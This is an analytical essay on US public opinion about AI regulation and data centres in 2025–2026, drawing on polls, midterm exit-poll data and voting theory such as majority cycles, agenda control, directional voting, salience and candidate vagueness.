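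In a 2023 survey, Anthis and colleagues repeated a YouGov question that presented the arguments for a six-month pause, and 69% supported the pause. When they framed the question from the critics' point of view instead, support was 66%. This is good evidence that one-sided arguments had little effect, although both versions asked respondents whether they "supported" something.

Another comparison from the same survey is less reassuring. Only 49% thought AI was developing too fast, yet 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow it down, so at least 22% backed a slowdown without thinking the pace too fast. Many of them may have been among the 19% who were unsure about the pace, and it is sensible to favour caution when unsure. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever their content, would produce the same pattern. Any such tendency had limits,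 because only 27% of the same sample agreed to legal rights for AI systems.

Acquiescence may add several points, perhaps as many as ten, to the 68% for the Sanders and Casar proposal. It can't explain the fall to 21%, because the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two policies, not to agree or disagree with one.

People may not hold firm views on AI policy, even if they use AI. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people don't learn how a licensing regime differs from a moratorium from using a chatbot. Still, guessing can't explain why a temporary ban wins heavily against no regulation and loses heavily against standards, because widespread guessing would push every two-way contest towards an even split.

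People's answers also vary with their other attitudes in ways one would expect if they held real opinions rather than guessing. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used the Sentience Institute's 2023 data, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support both slowing it and banning advanced forms of it, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures.

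People seem to firmly favour restraint in general but to be only loosely attached to any particular way of achieving it. The 68% is therefore a fair estimate of how many voters would accept the Sanders and Casar bill if the only alternative were rejecting it, but it overstates how many would prefer the bill to a rival party's safety law.

### Data centres

Pollsters rarely ask about computing power, but they often ask about data centres. Those polls are the closest thing to a regular measure of how voters feel about limiting computing power.

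Opposition to local data centres has risen fast. In December 2025, 42% of Emerson's respondents opposed a data centre in or near their community and 33% supported one. By July 2026, 63% were opposed and 27% in favour, which implies that the neutral group shrank from about 25% to 10%. Most of the net gain in opposition therefore came from people who had been neutral.

Several other surveys asked similar questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) covers a March poll by Quinnipiac, and *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, from the public radio station WSHU, covers Quinnipiac's September poll. TechRadar (2026) reported on an August survey of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap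 Pro, a data service on energy projects.

| Poll | Date | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson College Polling | December 2025 | 42% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Quinnipiac, in Quorum Report | March 2026 | 65% |
| Emerson College Polling | July 2026 | 63% |
| Heatmap Pro, in TechRadar | August 2026 | 75% |
| Quinnipiac, in WSHU | September 2026 | nearly 75% |

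Annenberg and Quinnipiac polls taken within weeks of each other in early 2026 differ by 16 points on opposition to data centres, probably because Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose. The trend is safer to rely on than any single figure, since Emerson, Quinnipiac and Annenberg all found opposition rising when they asked again. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Annenberg found a jump among both Democrats and Republicans. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans were opposed.

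Views may also be hardening. In June, Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026) called voters' opinions of data centres "deeply fluid" and found them receptive to sites that run on wind and solar power. That finding suited its client, Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy. By August, only 4% of Heatmap Pro's respondents said they would strongly support a local data centre, down from 13% a year earlier.

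Someone who opposes a data centre nearby does not necessarily want a halt to all of them. About 60% of Americans supported limits on new data centres in an AP poll from September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but "limits" could mean anything from zoning rules to a ban. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,202 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offered a more specific choice between clear rules on data centres and a moratorium on all new ones. Respondents preferred the rules by 57% to 23%. Support for the moratorium was about the same as support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative is mandatory standards.

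ARI's headline figure, that 71% of voters want "stronger rules or limits on construction", obscures this difference. It combines the 42% who think data centres bring benefits but need stricter rules with the 29% who think communities should limit building. Those two groups would disagree about whether to let a well-run project go ahead.

### Bills, water and noise, or AI itself

Most opponents of data centres seem to object to the buildings and their effects. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise, but the question listed only those three reasons, so it couldn't measure hostility to AI. A Gallup survey, summarised in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, gives a better idea of people's reasons. Half of the answers concerned resources and the environment (18% water, 18% energy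 and 14% wider environmental effects). Negative views of AI itself were the main concern for 14%.

Electricity prices may get too much attention. According to *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, a climate research institute, many Americans care more about how a data centre might affect life in their community than about electricity prices. ARI's survey doesn't show clearly which concern matters more, because each of the six possible harms it listed concerned between 73% and 77% of voters. The share who were *very* concerned varied more, at 53% for electricity bills, 49% for water and 42% for noise.

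Promises about bills and public consultation appear to reassure more people than promises about AI safety, as one would expect if the main objections to data centres are local. ARI asked about a proposed data centre that would disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needs and go through a public review. Only 24% would still stop it, and 58% would let it proceed. When the AI Policy Institute's survey attached AI safety rules to a local data centre, 38% still preferred a ban. Some of the difference must come from ARI not specifying that the site would be in the respondent's own community.

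There is very little direct evidence on compute caps. The closest question is in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, where 64% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The question is more than three years old, offered no alternative, and defined the limit by what the computers could produce. Respondents did not have to consider a threshold such as 10^25 operations, or what a company would have to give up to stay below it. In the same survey, 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI itself. The two figures are so close that many respondents were probably judging the AI and paying little attention to the data centres.

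A party that wanted to know whether voters would accept a compute cap would have to commission its own poll. It couldn't rely on polls about local data centres, because a cap would do nothing about electricity bills or noise.

### Age, sex and education

Survey results differ on whether younger Americans worry more about AI than older ones. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that under-30s were the most negative age group about AI's likely effect on the country. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year before.

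Other polls, by contrast, found older people more wary of AI than younger people. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 47% of 18- to 34-year-olds were optimistic about AI and 36% were pessimistic. Among people aged 65 and over, 41% were optimistic and 44% were pessimistic. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older people. A year earlier, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

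Some of the disagreement comes from how pollsters define age groups. Millennials were the most relaxed generation in that 2025 poll, so a group that runs up to 45 will look calmer than one that stops at 30. How pollsters recruit people may matter too. AP-NORC, Annenberg and Gallup recruit their panels at random, and all three found young people more negative. Blue Rose and YouGov use online panels whose members volunteer, and young adults who do so may well be unusually comfortable with technology.

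Differences by age also depend on the subject of the question. Fox News used the same method in both of its polls and got opposite results. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour a careful approach to AI. In May 2026, they were less likely to call regulation urgent (69% against 84%) and less likely to put the public interest ahead of innovation (66% against 88%). People can worry about AI without wanting the government to deal with it. Young people have particular reasons to worry because many are about to look for their first jobs, and Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI's effect on employment. But they may have less faith that regulation would help. Part of the reversal could also be chance, since a poll of about 1,000 voters includes few people under 30.

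None of this changes the median voter's position much, because in nearly all of these surveys that asked about speed or caution, a majority of each age group wanted AI developed more slowly or more carefully.

Differences between men and women are smaller but more consistent. Women were more likely than men to favour care over speed in the December Fox News poll. In the Blue Rose survey, men were optimistic about AI by 48% to 39%, while women were pessimistic by 43% to 40%.

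Education is much more closely linked to views on data centres than to views on AI. In July, Emerson found that 79% of respondents with postgraduate degrees opposed a local data centre, compared with 72% of those with college degrees and 37% of those whose education ended with high school. Blue Rose, which separated only its white respondents by education, found that 46% of graduates were optimistic about AI, compared with 41% of non-graduates. This suggests that fear of AI is not the main reason for opposition to data centres, at least among white graduates.

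## When AI policy has more than one dimension

Most Americans want companies to develop AI more slowly or more carefully, but a majority may not support any particular policy for doing so. Voters who favor caution disagree about who should write the rules, whether the United States should act alone, and whether to worry most about jobs, electricity bills or human survival, so they might oppose each other's preferred policies.

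In May 2026, a Fox News poll found that 54% of registered voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some voters must want companies and the federal government to share the job.

A party can support strict rules on data centres' electricity use while taking a relaxed approach to frontier AI. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, says he supports guardrails, but he wants companies to police safety themselves and fears that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. In the same week in September, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop data centres from pushing up household electricity bills, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs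 on AI* (2026).

The median voter theorem applies to one dimension of policy at a time. Mandatory standards won the AI Policy Institute's three-way test, but the options didn't specify whether other countries would follow the same rules. Once policies specify this too, a package that includes standards could lose to a different package.

### How majorities can go in circles

Each policy can be treated as a point on a map. Domestic strictness increases from left to right and reliance on international agreement increases from bottom to top, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Given two policies, each voter prefers the one closer to their ideal point.

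In 1967 the American economist Charles Plott worked out when a policy on such a map can survive every challenge. If the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, one voter's ideal point must be exactly at that policy, and the others must form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. Any change that pleases one member of a pair then displeases the other, and the voter in the middle opposes every change. In a large electorate, as Merrill, Grofman and Feld explain, voters must likewise be spread almost symmetrically around the policy, which is rare in real electorates.

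McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that without that symmetry, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy on the map to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters who don't judge policies purely by distance. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

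A small example shows how this happens. Three equal blocs of voters have these ideal points:

- The light-touch bloc is at (2,2). It wants few rules and little international agreement.
- The strict bloc is at (8,2). It wants tough rules that the country makes for itself.
- The treaty bloc is at (5,8). It wants moderate rules at home and a strong agreement with other countries.

Two of the three blocs want a strictness of at least 5, so a majority favors some caution. The table gives the distance from each bloc's ideal point to three packages, and each bloc prefers packages with lower numbers.

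| Package | Light-touch bloc | Strict bloc | Treaty bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (3.8,4) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| (5.5,4) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The light-touch and treaty blocs vote to replace (5,2) with (3.8,4). The strict and treaty blocs then replace (3.8,4) with (5.5,4), and the light-touch and strict blocs replace (5.5,4) with (5,2), restoring the original policy. Every vote is two blocs to one, and no bloc changes its preferences. Slightly different numbers wouldn't produce an unbeatable policy, because three equal blocs have one only if their ideal points lie on a straight line.

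### What an agenda setter gains

Cycles give power to whoever decides what comes up for a vote and in what order. Suppose current policy is (5,2) and the chair of a legislature belongs to the strict bloc. A direct proposal to move to the chair's ideal point, (8,2), would fail because both other blocs prefer current policy.

The chair can instead start with (8,4.5), which combines tough rules with a modest international agreement. The strict and treaty blocs vote for it. The chair then proposes (8,2), the strict bloc's preferred policy, which keeps the tough rules but drops most of the international agreement. The light-touch bloc helps to pass (8,2) because it dislikes (8,4.5) even more.

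Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explained why real chairs rarely have this much control over the outcome. British and American procedure normally puts current policy into the final vote. Even if (8,2) won the earlier votes, it would then lose to current policy, (5,2). Voters can also think ahead. If the chair had to announce both votes at the start, the treaty bloc would see that supporting (8,4.5) leads to (8,2), which it likes less than current policy, and would withhold its support.

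The chair must also know what everyone wants, and voters must care about tiny improvements. In the cycle above, the treaty bloc is only about 0.1 closer to (5.5,4) than to (3.8,4), so its members might not turn up to vote.

Legislatures also tend to divide issues up. Miller describes a rule under which members vote on one dimension at a time. In the example, the median bloc is at 5 on strictness and at 2 on international agreement, so separate votes produce (5,2). That package stays in place as long as nobody may propose changing both at once. Party leaders can sometimes get around this by combining subjects, as Senate Republicans did in 2025 when they tied federal broadband money to the freeze on state AI laws.

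Requiring more than a simple majority makes change even harder. If all three blocs had to agree, they couldn't replace any package inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so disagreement about AI there is more likely to cause deadlock than endless reversals.

Even without such rules, majority voting tends to pull policy towards the middle of the map. Feld and his co-authors measured this pull with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. A policy can lose to one further from the centre of the yolk, but each vote can move the outcome outwards by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the three-bloc example the radius is about 1.9, which leaves the chair plenty of room to move policy outwards. Miller expects the yolk to be fairly small in most electorates.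 In that case, reaching an extreme policy would take a long series of votes, with policy swinging wildly across the map along the way.

Miller also reports that, in theory, party competition leads to policies within four radii of the yolk's centre. Two vote-seeking parties should therefore end up in the same central area, but not necessarily at the same point.

### An experiment in seven countries

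Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied how much each dimension matters to people using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals: three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both, which produced judgements on 256,302 proposals.

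People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each. These figures understate people's preferences a little, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives about 53% each for government rules and international rules.

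| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | safety | government | international |
| Germany | safety | government | international |
| United States | safety | government | no clear preference |
| Brazil | safety | firms, slightly | international |
| South Africa | safety | no clear preference | international |
| India | safety, modestly | no clear preference | international |
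| China | no clear preference | government | national |

The preference for safety held across all three uses of AI. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten others. Left-right views made little difference to any of the three choices, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government rules more. People with degrees, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs gave less weight to safety and more weight to government rules than people with none of these.

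The three preferences also seem largely independent. People who liked safety rules liked them about as much whether governments or firms wrote them, so it is reasonable to treat the dimensions as separate here.

Some respondents paid little attention. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and people picked the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, whatever it contained. The order of the proposals therefore mattered about as much as whether they were about safety. Random ordering keeps this from biasing the comparison, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. A bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't include a pause as an option and covered uses of AI rather than the development of frontier models, so it shows that people put safety first but doesn't measure how strict they want the rules to be.

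### Acting alone or with other countries

The small average gap on international rules could mean that people hardly care, or that opposing views cancel out in the average. Americans do seem to be split into two camps. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted the country to coordinate with others on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone, while independents split evenly. The parties were much closer on putting the public interest ahead of innovation, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured.

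Views on coordination differed less by age than by party. Voters under 30 split almost evenly, while those aged 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%.

Republicans may hold their position less firmly than the poll suggests. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who put national sovereignty first were close to indifferent, with no clear preference for national rules. But those results combine seven countries, and many American Republicans may feel more strongly, especially when the other country is China.

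Because the electorate is so evenly divided, neither party would lose many votes by siding with its own supporters on coordination. The parties could move closer together on how strict the rules should be and still disagree about treaties.

### Does AI cut across left and right?

The political scientist Kyle Saunders thinks AI divides both parties. His *AIPolitics 18* (2026) maps American politics, with economic views running from left to right and social views from top to bottom. In 1960 the line between the parties was almost vertical, because they differed mainly on economics. It has since rotated about 90 degrees, and by 2024 it separated socially liberal, mostly college-educated Democrats from populist and conservative Republicans, who more often lack degrees.

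Saunders draws the AI divide at right angles to that line, so it splits each party in two. Among Democrats, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are on the anti-AI side, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is on the pro-AI side. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon are on the anti-AI side, and Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks are on the pro-AI side. Saunders cautions that the angles are only a visual aid and that the map describes politicians and donors, not voters.

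The labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" are also rough, and seem to describe attitudes to the industry better than positions on regulation. Newsom, for example, counts as pro-AI even though he signed the safety law SB 53.

Both parties have visible splits. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year data centre moratorium, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez had earlier called for a three-year one. On the right, Humans First, a group chaired by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, was protesting against data centres, and sources close to the Trump administration denied any alignment with it.

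On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at an event in Washington that the Future of Life Institute had organised. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, described AI as "scrambling traditional political alliances". Both men attacked the companies' leaders and wanted the federal government to restrain them, but they disagreed about nearly everything else:

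- **China.** Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital markets, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*.
- **Who should act.** Sanders called for a law and binding international rules. Bannon said the answer was "not legislation" but executive action by Trump, as Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reported.

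Sceptics say that the members of such alliances have a common opponent but disagree about policy. Saunders himself says this of the two anti-AI wings. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative who shared Sanders's fears predicted that the two of them would soon disagree about solutions.

The objection is mostly right but goes a little too far. Allies can have different ideal policies as long as there is one they both prefer to current policy. Sanders and Bannon might both accept binding safety duties in a bill that didn't mention China. But such a deal would be easy to break. Johnson's side could offer Bannon's supporters tighter controls on chip exports in return for lighter rules at home, and some of those supporters might prefer that. An alliance like this is better at blocking something both sides dislike, such as preemption without a federal standard,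 than at passing a law that lasts.

### Voting by direction

The models described so far assume that voters judge parties by how close their positions are to the voter's own. Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989) argued in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* that most people have only a vague sense of which way policy should go, though how strongly they feel about it varies. On this theory, voters want a party on their side of the issue, preferably one that is firmly committed.

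Directional theory measures positions from a neutral point and scores each party by multiplying the voter's position by the party's. For example, on a scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean stricter rules, a voter at +1 leans mildly towards strictness. One party offers mandatory standards at +2, and the other offers a pause at +4. If the voter chooses the closest position, they prefer standards, which are 1 away, to the pause, which is 3 away. Under directional theory, standards score 1 × 2 = 2 and the pause scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the voter prefers the pause.

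If most voters lean towards strictness, directional theory predicts that a party can gain by calling for a pause. But Rabinowitz and Macdonald assumed a "circle of acceptability", and a candidate outside it loses support among all voters (Merrill and Grofman 1998). A party that called for a pause could therefore do very well or badly, depending on whether voters thought it responsible or reckless.

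The AI Policy Institute's survey is evidence against the optimistic version. Its respondents mostly leaned towards strict regulation, so if they had judged by direction and found a ban acceptable, most would have chosen the temporary ban over standards, but only about a fifth did. However, the survey asked about policies, and people may judge politicians differently. A voter who wants standards might trust that a candidate who demands a pause will stand up to the industry.

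Voters might also support a pause because they expect politicians to deliver only part of what they promise. Political scientists call this discounting. Suppose current policy is at 2 on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, a voter wants 5, and governments usually get halfway from current policy to their promise. A party that promises 5 will deliver 3.5, and a party that promises 8 will deliver 5. The voter should choose the stricter party, even though its programme goes further than the voter wants.

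Rabinowitz and Macdonald found that American election surveys fitted directional theory better than distance voting, but researchers can rarely distinguish the theories with such data. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, calculated that only 2 of the 196 possible combinations of voter and candidate positions on a standard seven-point scale strongly test the theories. They designed survey experiments in which the theories predicted different choices and ran them on a nationally representative sample of Americans. On health care, 57.7% voted by distance, 27.6% by discounting and 14.7% by direction.

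If opinion on AI works the same way, about four in ten voters might reward a party for being stricter than they are. That would give parties a reason to go somewhat beyond the median voter, since current US policy is on the lax side. A full pause probably still wouldn't be the winning position, because distance voters would remain the majority. People in the experiment also knew exactly where the candidates stood and had nothing else to judge them by, which is never the case in real campaigns.

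What a party says about China could matter as much as its position on a pause. Bannon's supporters, for example, might be at roughly +3 on strictness and −3 on international agreement. Directional theory multiplies the voter's position by the party's on each dimension and adds the products. For a voter at (+3, −3), a party that wants a pause by treaty, at (+4, +4), scores 12 − 12 = 0. A party that wants slightly looser rules and no treaty, at (−1, −3), scores −3 + 9 = 6 and gets the vote. Distance voting gives the same result. The first party could win this voter back by proposing a pause without a treaty, at (+4, −4), which would score 24, but it would then have to answer Johnson's argument that China would pull ahead.

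## How much AI weighs in the vote, and why parties stay vague

In the examples so far, every dimension of policy counts equally. Real voters care much more about some issues than others, and in 2026 most of them cared more about prices than about AI. A party can therefore be far from voters on AI and still get their votes. Political scientists call the weight of an issue in a voter's choice its salience.

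### Backing the party further away on AI

Suppose a voter cares about two issues, AI and the cost of living. Let *w* be the weight on AI, a number between 0 and 1. The voter's distance from a party is then:

distance = *w* × (gap on AI) + (1 − *w*) × (gap on the cost of living)

The voter supports the party with the smaller total. In this example, both scales run from 0 to 10. Higher numbers mean stricter AI rules on one scale and more government action to hold down prices on the other.

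| | AI | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | 6 | 7 |
| Party A | 6 | 3 |
| Party B | 2 | 6 |

Party A has exactly the AI policy this voter wants but is 4 units away on other issues. Party B is 4 units away on AI and 1 unit away on other issues. If AI gets a tenth of the weight, Party A's overall distance is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and Party B's is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so the voter backs Party B. The voter would back Party A only if AI got more than three sevenths of the weight, about 43%.

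Party B has little reason to move towards this voter on AI, because it already has their vote. But a voter who finds the two parties equally close on the cost of living will choose between them on AI, however small *w* is. A few such voters can decide a tight race, so low salience weakens the pull of the median voter but doesn't remove it.

In November 2026, many Republicans seem to have voted as in the example. Most of them opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

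### Crucial to 23%, decisive for 1%

In the NBC News exit poll for the 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. That seems to contradict a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, which found that AI drove 1% of votes. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option" in a webinar that Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

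CNN and NBC published the same figures from the same survey, so CNN's don't independently confirm NBC's. The research firm SSRS ran the survey for the Associated Press and six broadcasters, including these two, as Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains. It interviewed about 75,000 voters before election day and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states, so chance can't account for much of the gap.

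The gap exists mainly because the pollsters asked different kinds of question. In the exit poll, voters rated each issue separately and could call any number of them crucial. Cygnal's figure measures how many voters put AI ahead of every other issue.

The two kinds of question can also give very different results for other issues. More than half of voters in the exit poll called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Far fewer picked either one in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), where voters had to choose a single issue. Echelon's founders, like Cygnal's, are Republican pollsters, but Echelon asked its question five months before the election. It also found that 1% of voters chose AI.

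| Issue | Crucial to vote (exit poll, November) | First choice from a list (Echelon, June) | First or second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | more than half | 14% | 29% |
| Cost of living | slightly fewer than for corruption | 29% | 46% |
| AI | 23% | 1% | 4% |

About four people call corruption crucial for every one who ranks it first, while for AI the ratio is about 23 to 1. These ratios are rough because the surveys were months apart and worded differently, but they suggest that even people who care a lot about AI nearly always care more about something else.

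Asking voters to rate an issue's importance shows how many take it into account, while asking them to pick their top issue shows how many might vote on it alone. Neither measures *w*. If every voter gave 35% of the weight to the cost of living, 30% to corruption, 20% to the state of democracy and 15% to AI, all of them could truthfully call AI crucial, but none would pick it as their top issue. A pollster who asked only for the top issue would find that nobody picked AI, even though a party that won voters over on AI could gain many votes.

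Ratings, by contrast, tend to exaggerate an issue's importance, because voters give up nothing by calling it crucial. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) reported that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, and about as many said the same of corruption, according to CBS News (2026). The 56% for data centres is less striking beside those figures.

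Answers to a question about the top issue also depend on which issues are listed. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite* gives the exit poll's early results as 39% for the economy, 32% for the state of democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for climate. These add up to 100% without AI or corruption, though more than half of the same voters called corruption crucial. Echelon did list AI, but someone who fears losing a job to AI might well choose "jobs and the economy", and someone who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill might choose "cost of living", so Echelon's 1% for AI is probably too low.

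Reports also differ on what the 23% were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the item as data centres, the Associated Press as AI, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as both. Some of those voters were probably thinking about a building site near their home rather than frontier AI.

AI seems to have decided very few votes by itself, and to have been one consideration among several for perhaps a quarter of voters. This is consistent with a third poll, by J.L. Partners, in which 33% of voters picked the cost of living or the economy and no other issue got more than 9% (Yeni Şafak, *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms*, 2026). These post-election polls all leave out people who stayed at home, including 35% of those who had voted for Trump in 2024. If anger about AI kept some of them away, a survey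 of voters wouldn't detect it.

Another approach is to look for a link between people's views and their votes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. That makes an effect on votes plausible, but the cause could run the other way, because people who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. An experiment that randomly varied candidates' positions on AI and prices would measure more directly how much each issue weighs in the vote.

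Voters can hold strong opinions about AI even when it has low salience. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. When a local ballot measure is only about data centres, voters don't have to weigh them against other issues, so *w* is effectively 1. The side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 such contests in November.

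### An issue that neither party owns

Parties also compete over which issues voters think about. The political scientist John Petrocik argued in 1996 that each party "owns" certain issues, meaning that voters trust it to handle them better than its rival. American voters have long trusted Democrats more on social welfare and Republicans more on crime and defence. A campaign gains by turning attention to the issues its party owns, even if nobody changes their mind about policy. Petrocik added that a party can briefly "lease" an issue when its rival is in office and things go badly.

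The American political scientist Donald Stokes made a related point in a 1963 critique of Downs. He distinguished position issues, on which voters want different policies, from valence issues, on which nearly everyone wants the same result, such as honest government. On a valence issue, voters judge which party is more likely to deliver that result. The median voter model doesn't apply to valence issues, because people who share a goal can't be placed at different points on a scale by what they want.

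About eight in ten Americans think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, which makes that goal close to a valence issue. Whether to pursue it through mandatory standards or a pause is a position issue. A politician who promises "guardrails" supports the goal without committing to a policy. If two parties both do this, they may appear to have converged even though their leaders have quite different laws in mind.

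On a valence issue, a reputation for competence is valuable, and neither party has much of one on AI:

| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both equally, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% | nearly 2 in 10 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 26% | 19% | 49% | not reported |

The March figures come from The Washington Times (2026), and the September ones from Pointer and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The October poll of 2,545 adults comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The "neither" column doesn't necessarily show growing distrust, because the three October answers add up to 94%, so people who thought the parties equally good probably had few other answers to choose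 from.

There is better evidence that Democrats have gained a little. The ABC poll found the parties roughly level in April, and by October the Democrats led by 7 points. This looks like what Petrocik calls a lease, a temporary advantage that comes from the incumbent's poor performance, since about two thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But most of that disapproval hasn't turned into trust in the Democrats. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

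In the early exit poll results, 43% of voters trusted Democrats more to handle the economy, 38% trusted Republicans more and 20% trusted neither. The Democrats' lead is about as large on AI, but far more people are uncommitted. A party that built a reputation for competence on AI could win over many of them, but only to the extent that they cared about the issue.

Surveys after the election do not clearly show which party voters trust more on AI. Cygnal asked about a crackdown on the assumption that Democrats would carry it out, so its question measured demand for action rather than trust in either party. The exit poll suggests that trust in the winning Democrats is limited more generally. CBS News noted that voters didn't overwhelmingly see Democrats as better able to handle key issues, and about one in five of those who backed a Democrat for the House had an unfavourable view of the party.

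### Why vagueness can pay

Politicians may prefer to keep their AI policies vague, even with so many voters uncommitted. In 1972 the American political scientist Kenneth Shepsle showed why candidates might choose to be vague. He treated a vague candidate as a lottery in which voters know roughly what they might get and how likely each outcome is.

A simple example has three voters, at 3, 6 and 9 on a scale of strictness. A clear candidate promises 6, the median. A vague candidate sounds sympathetic to both sides, and voters think he is equally likely to deliver 3 or 9. For the voter at 9, the clear candidate is 3 points away. The vague one will be either 0 or 6 points away, which is also 3 on average, so the choice depends on the voter's attitude to risk. A voter who badly wants 9, and regards 6 as not much better than 3, will take the gamble. The voter at 3 may also take it, if he regards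 6 as not much better than 9, and then the vague candidate beats the clear one by two votes to one.

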